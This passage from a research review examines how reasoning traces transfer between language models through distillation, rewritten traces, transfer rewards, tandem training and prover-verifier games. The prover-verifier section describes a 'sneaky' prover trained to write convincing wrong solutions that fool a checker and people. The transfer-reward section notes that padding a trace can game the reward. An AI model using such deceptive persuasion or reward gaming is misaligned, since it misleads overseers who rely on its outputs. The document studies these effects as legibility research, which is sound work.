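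| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 29.6 | 55.8 | 47.3 | 28.1 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 26.4 | 53.4 | 45.0 | 22.0 | 71.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 47.9 | 40.7 | 15.2 | 66.7 |
| Nemotron-Super (49B) | 82.3 | 33.0 | 56.4 | 48.3 | 23.7 | 72.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 33.0 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 27.1 | 77.4 |
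| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 31.2 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 77.2 |
| Magistral-Small (24B) | 71.0 | 30.6 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 68.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4 | 24.4 | 48.4 | 42.7 | 17.9 | 69.5 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 72.7 | 18.2 | 40.2 | 35.2 | 14.5 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 26.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 33.3 | 61.9 | 51.8 | 28.2 | 76.8 |

Stronger models often weren't better teachers. Qwen3-235B-Thinking beats QwQ-32B by 6 points on the benchmarks, but all five students scored higher when trained on QwQ-32B's reasoning, by 5.1 to 7.8 points. Four of the five also scored higher with QwQ-32B than with DeepSeek-R1, though one did so by only 0.3 points. Averaged over the students, performance had almost no correlation with the teacher's size and a weak correlation (0.23) with the teacher's accuracy.

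In experiments by Yang, Lai and colleagues, teachers that were good for one student were mostly good for the others, including students from a different model family. The ranking of the 11 teachers by how well they taught the Llama student correlates at 0.77 to 0.89 with the rankings from the four Qwen students. The researchers conclude that the value of a trace depends heavily on the student, but their table supports a milder conclusion.

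They also suggest that teachers from distant families are worse because their reasoning patterns are unfamiliar. GPT-OSS-120B was indeed the second-worst teacher for every student, after Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. But the Llama student did not learn best from a teacher in its own family. It learned less from Nemotron-Super, which Nvidia built from a Llama model, than from DeepSeek-R1 or four of the five Qwen teachers, including one with only 4 billion parameters.

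None of the students belongs to GPT-OSS's family, so the table doesn't show whether its style is private or just unusually terse. Terseness is a plausible explanation, because a student that learns to skip the steps GPT-OSS-120B leaves out must do them internally. Across all 11 teachers, students tended to do better with longer traces, with an average correlation of 0.53. These students all had at least 3 billion parameters, so this doesn't contradict the finding that smaller students had trouble with long traces.

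In Pal and colleagues' trace swap, OpenThinker-7B benefited most from reading GPT-OSS-20B's traces. As training data for a Qwen model of about the same size, however, GPT-OSS-20B's traces were among the three worst. A model may be able to use a compact trace that it can't learn to write, though this evidence is only suggestive because the tasks and models differ.

### Measuring how well a trace fits a student

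To predict which traces will help, Yang, Lai and colleagues look at the student's probabilities for the teacher's tokens before training. A token's surprisal is −ln P_s, which is high if the student found the token unlikely. Its rank is its place in the student's list of possible next tokens, with 1 for the most likely. The rank-surprisal ratio of a trace is

RSR = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ surprisal

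and lower is better. Here are three invented traces with three tokens each.

| Trace | Student's probabilities | Ranks | Total rank | Total surprisal | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.43 | 6.9 |
| New but plausible | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 2, 2, 3 | 7 | 5.12 | 1.4 |
| Alien | 0.01, 0.002, 0.02 | 15, 60, 9 | 84 | 14.73 | 5.7 |

The student has little to learn from the familiar trace because it would have written it anyway. The unfamiliar trace contains tokens to which the student assigns very low probability. The trace with the best ratio contains tokens that the student ranked near the top but not first.

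This measure predicts results well. The correlation between the 11 teachers' ratios and a student's later accuracy averaged 0.86 in absolute value across students, compared with 0.49 for average surprisal alone. For Qwen2.5-7B, traces from GPT-OSS-20B had an average surprisal of 1.36, about twice that of Qwen3-8B's traces, so they were unfamiliar as well as short.

The 0.86 correlation depends partly on limiting ranks to 100, which keeps a few very strange tokens from dominating the sum. The correlation was 0.70 both with a limit of 50 and with no limit. Each student had only 11 teachers, so the best limit could be different with other teachers.

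A simpler measure that doesn't depend on the student, based on how often certain words appear in the trace, reached 0.65. So a good part of what makes a trace useful for training is the same for every student, as the similar rankings of teachers suggested.

Researchers can also use the ratio to choose training data. For each problem, Yang, Lai and colleagues picked the trace with the lowest ratio from 33 candidates, three from each teacher. Students trained on these traces scored 6.4 to 8.4 points higher than with randomly chosen traces. Compared with using the best single teacher, four students gained 0.3 to 1.2 points and one lost 0.5. Scoring a trace takes one pass through the student, but generating 33 traces per problem takes a lot of compute. To choose a teacher instead of individual traces, 200 traces from each teacher were enough to come close to the best possible choice.

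### What students learn from a trace

A student model can learn from incorrect traces. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged 4,618 of QwQ-32B-Preview's mathematics traces in different ways and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. They averaged each trained model's scores over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training data | Average score |
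|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed, with their sentences | 63.0 |
| 50% of digits randomized | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits randomized | 62.0 |
| All digits randomized | 2.7 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 |
| 67% of steps replaced with steps inserted from elsewhere | 52.0 |

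Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that a trace's content hardly matters compared with its structure. Disturbing the order of the steps removed most or all of the benefit. Wrong answers and damaged arithmetic lowered scores by only a few points, which is close to the noise on such small benchmarks.

But the collapse when they randomized every digit shows that content matters too. Chance may explain why randomizing 70% of the digits was still tolerable. At that level, the right digit still appears 37% of the time, because a random digit is sometimes right, while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. The right digit is therefore still the best guess, and the student can keep the arithmetic it has already learned. When every digit is random, the right one is no more likely than any other, and the student learns to write nonsense.

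This student was already good at mathematics, so it probably mainly lacked the habit of trying an approach, checking it and backtracking. That habit isn't specific to one model, since the same student also learned it from about 16,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, which has a different base model. Those traces raised its average on mathematics and coding from 54.2% to 69.4%.

Smaller student models from other families also benefit from R1's traces. In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) had R1 answer questions from many fields, then trained an 8B Llama model and a 7B Qwen model on its traces. Performance rose steadily with the amount of data, even when they chose the examples at random. Difficult questions that required varied strategies helped most per example. Since R1 was trained with RLVR, these gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that such training makes a model's reasoning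 useful mainly to the model that produces it.

### Testing whether the student can continue

Even if most traces transfer, some may suit a particular student badly. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called prefix recovery to find these traces before training. The student is given the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and tries to finish it four times from each point. The recovery score is the share of attempts that succeed, so a student that succeeds once, twice and four times scores 7 out of 12, or 58%.

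On the same 1,000 solutions, average recovery rose from 71.0% for a 0.6B Qwen3 student to 85.5% for a 1.7B student and 91.9% for a 4B student. The researchers had split the solutions into 500 "robust" and 500 "fragile" ones, based on how likely the smallest student was to succeed. For that student, the gap in recovery between the two groups was 66 percentage points after a quarter of the solution but only 23 after three quarters. Across all prefixes, the gap shrank from 46.0 points for the smallest student to 14.4 for the largest.

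This suggests that larger students can continue most of the solutions that smaller ones can't. The score doesn't show how much the solutions helped, because it doesn't subtract how often each student succeeds without a prefix. All the models are Qwen3 models, so the test also can't show whether a related student recovers better than an unrelated one.

Li, Guo and colleagues use prefix recovery to diagnose when a more demanding kind of training is worthwhile. Ordinary distillation rewards only the token that the teacher wrote. Their alternative, reverse-KL distillation, compares the student's probabilities for the whole vocabulary with the teacher's, so the student also learns which other tokens would have been reasonable. Compared with no distillation, it raised the 0.6B student's scores by 4.3 points on olympiad mathematics and 3.7 on coding. The 4B student gained 0 points on mathematics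 and 1.8 on coding.

They attribute the shrinking gains to the larger students' higher recovery. However, they trained all the weights of the two smaller students but only small add-on matrices in the larger ones, which could also have reduced the gains. The test requires 12 attempts per solution for each student, and the training requires the teacher's full probabilities.

### Rewriting the teacher's traces

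Instead of measuring the mismatch, Luo, Mao and colleagues try to remove it. They argue that reinforcement learning makes models good solvers without making them good teachers, and their method, CARD, turns a solver's trace into a teaching trace. (Another option is to train the teacher itself to explain, which the next section covers.)

CARD works in four steps:

1. A judge model looks for failed steps in DeepSeek-R1's traces, meaning attempts that R1 later abandoned.
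2. A rewriter model with 7 or 8 billion parameters learns, through GRPO, to rewrite traces. Its instructions are to remove dead ends, fill in logical leaps and keep useful checks.
3. A rewrite earns nothing if it still contains a failed step or mentions that it is a rewrite. Otherwise, it earns more if the student finds its wording predictable, and if the student's probabilities for the answer stay close to what they were after the original trace.
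4. The trained rewriter rewrites only the traces with failed steps, 8,819 out of 30,000, and the student trains on the full set.

| Student | Mathematics, raw traces | Mathematics, CARD | Other subjects, untrained | Other subjects, raw traces | Other subjects, CARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.4 | 13.8 | 28.5 | 27.5 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.5 | 33.9 | 54.6 | 54.5 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8 | 54.2 | 70.0 | 56.3 | 71.1 |

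All three students gained about 2.4 points in mathematics. Repeating the Qwen experiment with three random seeds gave an average gain of 2.6 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

The gain of nearly 15 points in other subjects comes mostly from avoiding the damage done by raw mathematics traces. Training on those traces had lowered Qwen's score in these subjects by almost 14 points, while CARD left it slightly above where it started. A much simpler method did nearly as well on those subjects. When the researchers replaced the same 8,819 traces with correct ones that the untrained Qwen model had written itself, the trained model scored 70.5%. That method didn't improve mathematics, though, so the rewritten traces did have some additional benefit.

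Some of the mathematics gain comes from removing failed steps. Replacing the flawed traces with other R1 traces that had no failed steps raised Qwen from 51.8% to 52.7%, more than a third of CARD's improvement. The rest could come from filled gaps or more familiar wording, but the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

Rewriting helped even when the rewriter was fitted to a different student. The 3B Llama student scored 33.0% with a rewriter rewarded for suiting Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 33.9% with one fitted to the student itself and 31.5% with raw traces. A rewriter fitted to the 1B Llama model brought it to only 32.3%, which suggests that a mismatch between model families wasn't the main problem. The experiments include no teacher trained without reinforcement learning, so they don't show that reinforcement learning caused the flaws CARD repairs.

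The whole procedure took 416 GPU hours for the 7B student. Training and applying the rewriter took about 288 of those hours, roughly nine times the 32 hours spent training the student. A developer could reduce the time per student by reusing one rewriter for several students.

### Choosing corrections the student could have written

Zhu and colleagues start from the student's mistakes. The student tries each problem five times, and a program sorts the problems that the student sometimes gets wrong into three groups. In "stubborn" cases, the student fails at least three times and at least 80% of its wrong answers agree. In "inconsistent" cases, it also fails at least three times, but its wrong answers vary more. In "sporadic" cases, it fails once or twice.

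The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, then sees one of the student's failed attempts. It keeps the correct beginning and writes five different corrections, with instructions that depend on the group. For a stubborn error it attacks the misconception from several angles, and for a sporadic one it changes as little as possible. After discarding corrections with wrong answers, the method scores each of the others by

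(1/n) Σ log P_s(c_i | x, p, c_<i)

where p is the correct beginning that the teacher kept and the c_i are the n tokens in the first eight sentences of the correction. The highest score wins, so the student trains on the correction whose opening it was most likely to write.

The method considers only the opening of the correction because that is the part the student has trouble predicting. In 200 examples, the average log-probability of a token was about −0.85 overall but fell to about −3.5 where the correction began, then recovered within roughly 25 tokens.

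Choosing among the same correct candidates by this score instead of at random raised the average over five mathematics benchmarks from 76.6% to 79.0% for an 8B Llama student, and from 79.0% to 80.0% for DeepSeek-Math-7B. Zhu and colleagues ran each comparison once, and scores in their main experiment varied by about 0.3 to 0.4 points between seeds, so the first gain is more certain than the second.

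Sorting the errors mattered more than choosing the most reachable correction. When the teacher was told to make a minimal change for every error, the Llama student's average fell to 72.9%. A minimal change probably works poorly for a student with a deep misconception.

This score only appears to conflict with the rank-surprisal ratio, which penalizes traces that the student already finds likely. Every candidate here corrects a mistake that the student made, so the student can learn from even the most familiar one.

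Most of the computation goes into sampling. In one pass over the 395,000 training problems, the student makes nearly two million attempts. For the Llama student, about 63,000 calls to the teacher follow. The largest version of the training set required a second full pass.

### Letting the student write and the teacher score

On-policy distillation attacks the problem of unfamiliar situations directly. The student writes a solution, and the teacher gives its own probability for every token in it. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) writes the usual loss as the average, over the student's own solutions, of

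Σ log [P_s(y_t | x, y_<t) / P_T(y_t | x, y_<t)]

where P_T is the teacher's probability. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.3, the token adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the loss, and training makes it less likely. If the student gave 0.2 and the teacher 0.4, the token subtracts 0.69 and becomes more likely. The student gets a signal at every token, in exactly the situations that its own writing leads to.

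The teacher now has to read the student's text, so a mismatch between them can still cause problems. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* finds that the teacher's guidance gets weaker further along the student's text. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) attributes a similar problem to the student's mistakes, after which the teacher's probabilities become an unreliable guide to what the student should write next.

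*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes cases in which the student finds a correct solution that the teacher would have been unlikely to write, and ordinary on-policy distillation pushes the student away from it. The paper proposes a method that checks the final answer and uses a correct solution only if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and a wrong one only if the teacher assigns it a lower probability. This matters when the teacher has a terse or peculiar style, because it might assign a low probability to a student's plain, complete solution.

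The method also can't easily teach a step that the student never tries. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) points out that each update directly changes only the tokens the student sampled. If the decisive idea has a probability of one in a million, the student will almost never write it, so the teacher will almost never get to rate it highly. Imitating a written trace doesn't have this limitation.

The choice of teacher also matters. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds that a teacher's success can be predicted by whether it gives higher probabilities to the tokens in the student's correct attempts than to those in the student's wrong ones. The best teacher isn't always the strongest or the easiest to imitate. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) reports that training becomes unstable when teacher and student differ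 widely. Its "cross-family" example pairs a Qwen2.5 student with a Qwen3 teacher, so even two generations of models from the same developer can differ enough to matter.

The method is difficult to test with more distant families. Luo, Mao and colleagues note that it needs the teacher's probabilities and assumes that both models divide text into the same tokens. Developers of closed models often don't release those probabilities. Distillation on written traces requires neither the probabilities nor shared tokens, which is one reason it remains common.

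How much a student can learn this way also depends on what it lacks. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tests procedures and facts separately in artificial tasks. When the teacher had a procedure the students lacked, all four students went from almost no correct solutions to more than 95%. When the teacher instead had facts the students lacked, none of them got past about 30%. The remaining errors clustered where the answer depended on a fact the student had never seen. There, the teacher assigned high probability to the right digits, while the student spread its probability over candidates it could not tell apart.

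## Training a model to write reasoning that others can use

CARD and similar methods rewrite traces that a model has already finished. Developers can also change what the model is rewarded for during training. RLVR rewards a model only for its own correct answers, so any reward for helping others has to come from another reader's use of the text. In the methods below, another model finishes the trace, checks it, learns from it, or chooses its sentences. These are different tests, and Roytburg and colleagues note that earlier work defines legibility inconsistently. The definition matters more when it is used as a reward, because the model being trained learns to pass that particular test.

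### Rewarding a trace that another model can finish

Lee and colleagues add one term to RLVR's reward. The writer produces a complete solution. A program keeps the first part of it, a random share between 30% and 90% of the tokens, and gives that prefix to a frozen reader, which finishes the solution once. The writer earns

a × 1[writer's answer is right] + t × 1[reader's answer is right] + format reward

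In the main experiment, a is 0.1 and t is 1, so the reader's success counts ten times as much as the writer's own.

The writer answers 17 × 24 correctly 95% of the time after either the full or the short trace from the first section, so RLVR gives both the same average reward. If the other reader succeeds 70% of the time from a random prefix of the full trace and 35% of the time from a prefix of the short one, the full trace's average reward, leaving out the format reward, is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.70 = 0.795, and the short one's is 0.445. In a group with one of each, these averages give advantages of +0.175 and −0.175, so training now makes the trace that writes out the steps more likely.

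The formula doesn't subtract the reader's score without a trace, but as with RLPR, that score would cancel within each group of attempts anyway.

The writer was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the reader was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table gives the writer's percentage scores when it works alone after training. "Vote" is the score of its most common answer over 64 attempts (16 for GPQA).

| Benchmark | Measure | Untrained | RLVR | Transfer reward |
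|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Accuracy | 71.0 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| | Vote | 82.6 | 82.2 | 84.2 |
| GSM8K | Accuracy | 89.1 | 89.4 | 92.0 |
| | Vote | 93.3 | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| AIME 2024 | Accuracy | 9.8 | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| | Vote | 16.7 | 18.9 | 21.1 |
| AMC 2023 | Accuracy | 46.2 | 52.8 | 53.5 |
| | Vote | 60.8 | 61.7 | 67.5 |
| GPQA | Accuracy | 32.4 | 33.0 | 34.8 |
| | Vote | 35.2 | 37.0 | 37.7 |

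The transfer reward scores higher in every row, but often by very little. Elsewhere in the paper, the same RLVR setting scores 76.8% on MATH-500 instead of 76.2%, which would cut the accuracy gain from 0.8 points to 0.2. The 2-point gain in the vote is ten problems out of 500. AMC and AIME are so small that the gains in the vote are about two problems on AMC and less than one on AIME. The most reliable gain is the 2.6 points in accuracy on GSM8K, a much larger set. Lee and colleagues repeated the evaluations with three random seeds but don't report repeating the training, so we don't know how much the results of a second run would differ.

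The gain in the 64-attempt vote also depends on the weights. With a and t both at 1, the vote's accuracy on MATH-500 was 82.0%, slightly below RLVR's. With a at 1 and t at 0.1, it was 81.2%. In votes over 16 attempts, all three settings beat RLVR's 80.2%, though the last one did so by only 0.4 points.

The clearest benefit may be faster training. The transfer reward needed 40 training steps to reach the accuracy that RLVR reached in 100. The reader adds about 7% to the computation per step, so total computation was 57% lower. Lee and colleagues attribute the speedup to a richer signal about the reasoning process. A simpler possibility is that the reward is less noisy because each trace now gets two tests instead of one. The paper doesn't check whether the second test has to come from a different model, which it could have done by having a frozen copy of the writer finish the prefixes.

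### Does it help readers other than the one in training?

Lee and colleagues also measured transfer directly. The writer's prefixes helped the 3B Qwen reader more than RLVR's did at every cut from 10% to 90%, and the gap widened during training, partly because transfer under RLVR fell late in the run. Because the same reader supplied the reward, the test shows that training achieved what it rewarded, but it doesn't show whether the traces became clearer to other readers.

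The closest evidence comes from changing the reader used in training. The table shows how the Qwen writer performed on MATH-500 after training with each reader. The last column shows the share of problems it answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts.

| Reader during training | Accuracy | Vote | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained writer | 71.0 | 82.6 | 95.2 |
| None (RLVR) | 76.2 | 82.2 | 92.2 |
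| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.0 | 84.2 | 95.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.6 | 82.8 | 95.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.0 | 82.0 | 95.2 |

With the Llama reader, most of the gain over RLVR disappeared. Accuracy was 2.2 points lower than with RLVR, and voting solved one fewer problem. The writer could still solve nearly every problem at least once, an ability that RLVR had reduced. Lee and colleagues interpret this as preserved diversity, but the training may have changed the model less, since it raised accuracy by only 3 points.

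Lee and colleagues suggest that stronger readers give a more informative signal. Size alone can't explain the result, because the 1.5B Qwen reader worked better than a Llama reader with twice as many parameters. The Qwen writer and readers might share a style, or even content that Llama can't use, which would be a warning sign for this approach. Alternatively, the Llama reader might be worse at mathematics than the smaller Qwen reader.

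Another experiment in the paper favors the second explanation. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reader from the same family, Llama-3.2-3B. RLVR raised the writer's accuracy on MATH-500 from 24.8% to 50.0%, while the transfer reward raised it only to 45.0%. The transfer reward did better on the vote, which scored 63.4%, compared with 59.8% with RLVR and 60.8% before training. So in both runs with the 3B Llama reader, the transfer reward left the writer less accurate than RLVR did, whether or not the writer was also a Llama model. A reader that often fails to finish good prefixes would have this effect, because the writer earns only 0.1 when it answers correctly and the reader doesn't. Two runs are too few to settle the matter. It would help to train a Llama writer with a Qwen reader, or to give a Llama reader the traces of the writer trained with Qwen.

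The reward can also encourage answer leakage, because padding a trace after the answer raises the reward, just as it raises transfer utility. If a trace ends with the answer, no prefix cut between 30% and 90% of its length includes it. If the writer then adds an equally long double-check, two-thirds of the prefixes include the answer. Lee and colleagues don't report how often the prefixes contained the answer or how training affected the length of the traces.

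The paper includes one problem that both trained models solved as an example of RLVR's less coherent reasoning, but the difference is slight. The only slip in the RLVR solution seems to be that one expression still contains the variable k after the model has replaced it, and the derivation holds despite this.

### Taking turns with a weaker model

The two models can also write the solution together instead of handing over once. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) train a "senior" model by having it take turns with a frozen "junior" model. After each unit of text, such as a word or sentence, a program randomly picks which model writes the next one. Training makes a solution more likely if the pair reached the right answer and discards it otherwise. The senior has to write text that the junior can continue from any point, so adding a double-check at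 the end no longer helps much.

In this experiment, the senior is a version of Llama-2-7b fine-tuned on GSM8K. Its solutions repeat each calculation in double angle brackets, as in "<<14/2=7>>". The junior is the ordinary chat version, which doesn't write this way. At the start, 99% of the senior's solutions used the brackets. After 20 training updates, none did, and the senior's accuracy stayed above the junior's. In other runs, the junior worked in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, and the senior switched to the junior's language.

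So a reward for joint success can remove a writer's habits quickly, without anyone having to list them. It's less clear that the brackets had hindered the junior, since they only repeat arithmetic already in the sentence and the junior could probably have ignored them. The senior may have dropped them because the junior wrote about half of every successful solution without brackets. West and colleagues mention the option of leaving the junior's words out of the update. If the update includes them, it trains the senior to imitate the junior directly.

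Imitation would be a serious drawback with a much weaker partner, because the senior could lose methods along with jargon. The senior started at 39% on GSM8K and the English-speaking junior at 24%, so the senior could lose considerable accuracy and still outscore the junior. Both models also come from the same base model, so this experiment, too, doesn't test readers from other families.

### Training against a checker

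A reader can also judge a finished solution. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model that writes solutions, the prover, against a much smaller model that checks them, the verifier. All the models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the problems were grade-school math.

Depending on its prompt, the prover should convince the checker with either correct solutions (the helpful role) or wrong ones (the sneaky role). Without the sneaky role, the prover could learn to write whatever the checker scores highly, right or wrong. The checker learns from the sneaky solutions to catch errors it previously missed.

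Training goes in rounds:

1. The checker learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a mixture from the original prover and from both roles in earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains against that checker with reinforcement learning, half the time in each role.
3. Both models go back to their original weights, and the next round starts with the new solutions in the checker's training data.

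For each problem, the program subtracts the average checker score from every solution's score. A solution with a below-average score gets a reward of −1, whatever its answer. A solution with an above-average score v gets a reward of +v if its answer suits the role and −v if it doesn't.

Suppose the prover writes three solutions in the helpful role. The first is correct and the checker scores it +1, the second is wrong and scores +0.5, and the third is correct but scores −1.5. The prover's rewards are +1, −0.5 and −1. The third solution gets the lowest reward, even though it's correct, because the checker gave it a low score.

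Training a model to write legible reasoning sacrifices some accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), reports about 60% accuracy for a prover trained this way, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct.

In return, the solutions became easier for people to judge. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. When the researchers trained the prover only for correct answers, the contractors became slower and less accurate as training went on. The solutions grew longer, often solving a problem several ways, and later became largely unintelligible. When the prover was trained with the checker, the contractors' accuracy and speed improved over the rounds. By the end, the trained prover solved many more problems than the original model,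 which had learned from human-written mathematics, and the contractors judged its helpful solutions about as well as the original model's.

This is some of the most direct evidence that accuracy training can make reasoning worse for other readers. It isn't evidence of a private language, though, because a 45-second limit penalizes any long solution. Sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch as training went on, but that result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

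The checker's size mattered. Checkers with roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's training compute worked well. With a checker that had only a ten-thousandth of that compute, training was unstable, and the prover filled its solution to a problem about a father's age with promises to define "useful concepts" and sums of dollars. With a checker as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but poorly legible. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that badly chosen settings caused these problems, but they suspect that a very weak checker can't check anything and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a checker much like itself.

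The checker can also learn to score well by recognizing the sneaky style, without examining the mathematics. In the first round, the two roles soon developed styles so different that even a very small model could tell them apart almost perfectly. This separation faded in later rounds with the reward above. It persisted, and training went worse, with a reward that put having the right kind of answer first and convincing the checker second.

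### Keeping the accuracy by adding a translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the tax by letting one model solve the problem in any way it can and training another to rewrite the solution so that a checker can follow it. Kim and Lee built this system. They first trained a Llama-2 solver only for correct answers. They then trained a translator, also based on Llama-2, to rewrite the solutions while keeping the answers. The checker was a smaller model from a different family, Qwen2.

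The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it sees the correct answer and writes a convincing argument for a wrong one. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, in which case it loses reward for convincing the checker.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
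| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator loses almost no accuracy compared with the solver, which is unsurprising because it is meant to repeat the solver's answer and did so for 99.8% of the test problems. The comparison with the ordinary game probably exaggerates the translator's benefit. The prover in that game lost 35 points compared with the solver, far more than Kirchner and colleagues' prover lost. Kim and Lee say the prover in the ordinary game may have done worse because it couldn't reason before writing its proof.

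The translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but Kim and Lee didn't test them on people, so how much they help a reader is still uncertain. "Faithful" here means only that the final answers match, so the translator could replace the solver's reasoning with a different argument for the same result. A reader could use that argument to check the answer, but not to learn how the solver reached it. The solver's own trace is as hard to read as before.

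### Rewarding explanations that teach

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, goes a step further and doesn't ask the writer to solve the problem at all. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) give a teacher model both the question and its solution. The teacher writes an explanation that connects them. A program moves the explanation into a student's thinking, with only the question before it, and measures how likely the student finds the solution. The reward is

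S − 3 × D

S is the student's average log-probability for the tokens of the solution, given the question and the explanation. D is the average KL divergence between the teacher and the student, which measures how far apart their probabilities are at each token of the explanation. The usual KL penalty instead compares the teacher with an earlier version of itself. Both S and D also include a small term for their worst token, so that a single step the student can't follow still affects the score when the text is long.

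The second part is meant to stop answer leakage. Because the teacher is given the solution and the student isn't, their probabilities differ most where the teacher uses the solution without having derived it. Suppose the teacher opens with "408" when explaining 17 × 24, and gives that token a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.001. The token adds 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.001), or about 6.1, to the divergence. If the teacher instead opens with "24" to begin splitting the number, and the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, the token adds only about 0.26. Once the explanation has reached 340 + 68, the student also gives "408" a high probability, so stating it adds almost nothing to the divergence.

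Cetin and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen teacher this way and then trained students on its explanations of about 17,000 problems. The table gives the 7B Qwen student's average score on AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA.

| Training data for the student | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1's traces, edited | 46.6 |
| Teacher's explanations, full reward | 49.5 |
| Teacher's explanations, no worst-token terms | 47.4 |
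| Teacher's explanations, no D term | 34.1 |

Without D, the teacher repeated the solution, and the student did worse than with no training. This is probably the best demonstration of why raising another model's probability of the right answer isn't enough. A copied answer raises that probability as much as possible without teaching the reader anything it can use on the next problem.

A small teacher trained with the full reward taught slightly better than the far larger DeepSeek-R1. A 32B student scored 73.2% with the small teacher and 71.5% with R1, but a single AIME problem accounts for more than half of that difference. The small teacher's explanations were also 39% longer than R1's edited traces, and students in the previous section tended to learn more from longer ones.

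Another comparison better shows what accuracy training does. Cetin and colleagues trained a second 7B Qwen model with ordinary RLVR and used its traces to prepare a student for a further round of RLVR. The student ended at 38.6%, compared with 40.8% for a student with no preparation and 50.5% for one prepared with the teacher's explanations. When GPT-4.1-mini tidied the RLVR model's traces first, the result rose to 43.9%, so the traces' format and structure were part of the problem.

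That 12-point gap is weaker evidence against RLVR as training for a teacher than it looks, because the two models differed in other ways. The explaining teacher saw the correct solutions and had learned from a set of R1's traces before its reinforcement learning began. Even before reinforcement learning, it could write useful explanations. The researchers had it write 16 for each problem, ranked them by the reward, and trained a separate student on each rank. The correlation between the ranking and the students' scores was above 0.89. The top-ranked explanations produced 90% of the gain from R1's traces, or about 6.7 points, compared with 10.3 for the finished teacher. So the reward is a good measure of how helpful an explanation is, but much of the benefit came from choosing among explanations that the model could already write.

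The teacher, all its students, and the student that supplies the reward are Qwen models, so the results can't rule out that the explanations suit Qwen models in particular. They also can't show how the teacher would have solved a problem without being given the answer, though this hardly matters for training data. The method needs a known solution for every problem, so it can't produce explanations for questions that nobody has answered yet.

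### Choosing sentences that don't surprise another model

Pal and colleagues bring in other models without training anything. Generator models each look at the problem and the trace so far, and propose sentences of up to 15 tokens. Another model, the evaluator, scores the candidates by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the sentence's tokens)

The sentence with the lowest perplexity is added to the trace, and the generators continue from there. For example, two candidates with average log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1.2 have perplexities of about 1.6 and 3.3, so the first is added. The process stops when a generator ends its thinking or the trace reaches a maximum length.

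The method is meant to filter out phrasing peculiar to one model, because another model should assign it a low probability. On MedCalc-Bench, the method increased agreement among readers most when GPT-OSS-20B was the evaluator, but on instruction induction the best ensemble used it as a generator. Readers can also agree on wrong answers, and accuracy hardly changed. With stated answers removed, the five readers' average accuracy on MedCalc-Bench was between 0.38 and 0.40 with three different ensembles, compared with between 0.37 and 0.39 with traces from the three strong models alone.

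Nemotron, the weakest reader, may have benefited more. It scored 0.39 with a trace built from QwQ and DAPO sentences that GPT-OSS selected, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 with the strong models' individual traces. Removing the stated answers had lowered its score by only 1 point with the ensemble's trace, from 0.40, but by 7 to 13 points with the individual traces. This could mean that the ensemble's trace spells out more of the calculation, or that more hints of the answer survived, since the 15-token limit can split a conclusion into pieces that are harder to recognize. Nemotron scored only 0.28 and 0.34 with the other two ensembles' traces, and with 100 problems, none of these differences is reliable.

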